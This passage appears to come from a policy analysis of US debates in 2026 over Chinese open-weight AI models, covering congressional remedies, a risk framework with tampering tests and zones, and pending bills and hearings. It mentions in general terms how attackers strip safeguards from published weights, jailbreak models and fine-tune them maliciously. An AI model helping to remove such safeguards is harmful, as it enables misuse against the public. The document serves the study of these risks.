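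| Concern | Evidence cited in the 2026 dispute | Relevance of a stripped model's harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by anyone | Tests of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, breaches in South Korea | A first step, which needs a comparison with other models |
| Security for users | Tests for hidden instructions and insecure code | Very little, since companies use the models for ordinary work |
| Dependence on China | Market share, prices, licence terms | None |

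The committees' proposed remedies mostly address the second and third concerns. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, records of which AI components a product contains, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of government systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

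A rule about what federal contractors install would not have stopped the attacker in South Korea. The American open-weight initiative could increase the risk of misuse. If it produced a model better at hacking than GLM-5.3, attackers could download that model and remove its safeguards too. Independence from China may still justify this, but the committees would need to compare the risk of misuse with the risk of depending on China.

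A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, also supports restrictions, but only after the government has tested Chinese models and set standards. The article says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, which appeared within days, shows that governments can publish faster. The article estimates that a strong testing programme, with regular evaluations of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year.

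The article's proposed standards include resistance to jailbreaks, and a model that met all of them "would be considered safe". Those standards may be good enough for a company choosing a chatbot for its customers, but they aren't for weights that an attacker can alter.

### Guidance on testing before release

Tse and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* asks developers for evidence that the July letter lacked. Its main recommendations on testing are:

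- Before training, estimate the model's likely safety gap.
- Before release, run tampering tests.
- Give auditors full access to the weights and the model's internal workings.
- Compare the model with existing tools and closed models.
- Repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training, the design, the tools or the form of release.

The framework describes four levels of attacker, from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. A company can try to keep some of them from using a closed model, but attackers at all four levels can use a model once its weights are published. Tse and colleagues therefore suggest that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

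Developers then place the model in one of three zones. A green model is safe to publish in full, but only if the risk from uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions is also acceptable. A yellow model needs a staged or restricted release, such as access for vetted researchers. Developers suspend the release of a red model.

A model is red if it crosses a fixed "red line", so a developer couldn't excuse it by showing that equally dangerous models were already available. This deals with the problem of accumulation for the most dangerous models. Below the red lines, the framework is less definite. It recommends a lower threshold for open weights, but also treats a model as adding minimal risk if it only repeats what is readily available elsewhere. A model could therefore be above the threshold and still add almost no risk. Tse and colleagues leave such cases to a "holistic judgment", so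 two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

The framework is voluntary. Its co-author Z.AI publishes some of the models the framework would apply to, which gives the company practical knowledge and a reason to prefer flexible rules.

### Bills and hearings in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so the Republican chairmen behind the House report will lose their chairmanships in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand safety incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. The reported changes don't address publishing model weights.

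Lawmakers from both parties are also trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. These limits would address Amodei's main worry and might delay the next capable Chinese model, but they would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, mainly because of a scandal over chip sales to China. In testimony early that month, he defended open models but said that both open and closed models should be used with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. Amodei's wording is similar, but he wants the evaluation to be compulsory.

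The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* announces a December 10 subcommittee hearing on advanced AI, encryption and America's readiness for a major incident. The four witnesses include the head of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, and a fellow of the AI Now Institute. The notice doesn't mention open weights.

By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The current definition of a frontier model requires more than 10²⁶ operations of computing power, so an efficiently trained open-weight model could fall below that threshold and still be among the best at hacking. The department does not have to review the law's exclusion for public information.
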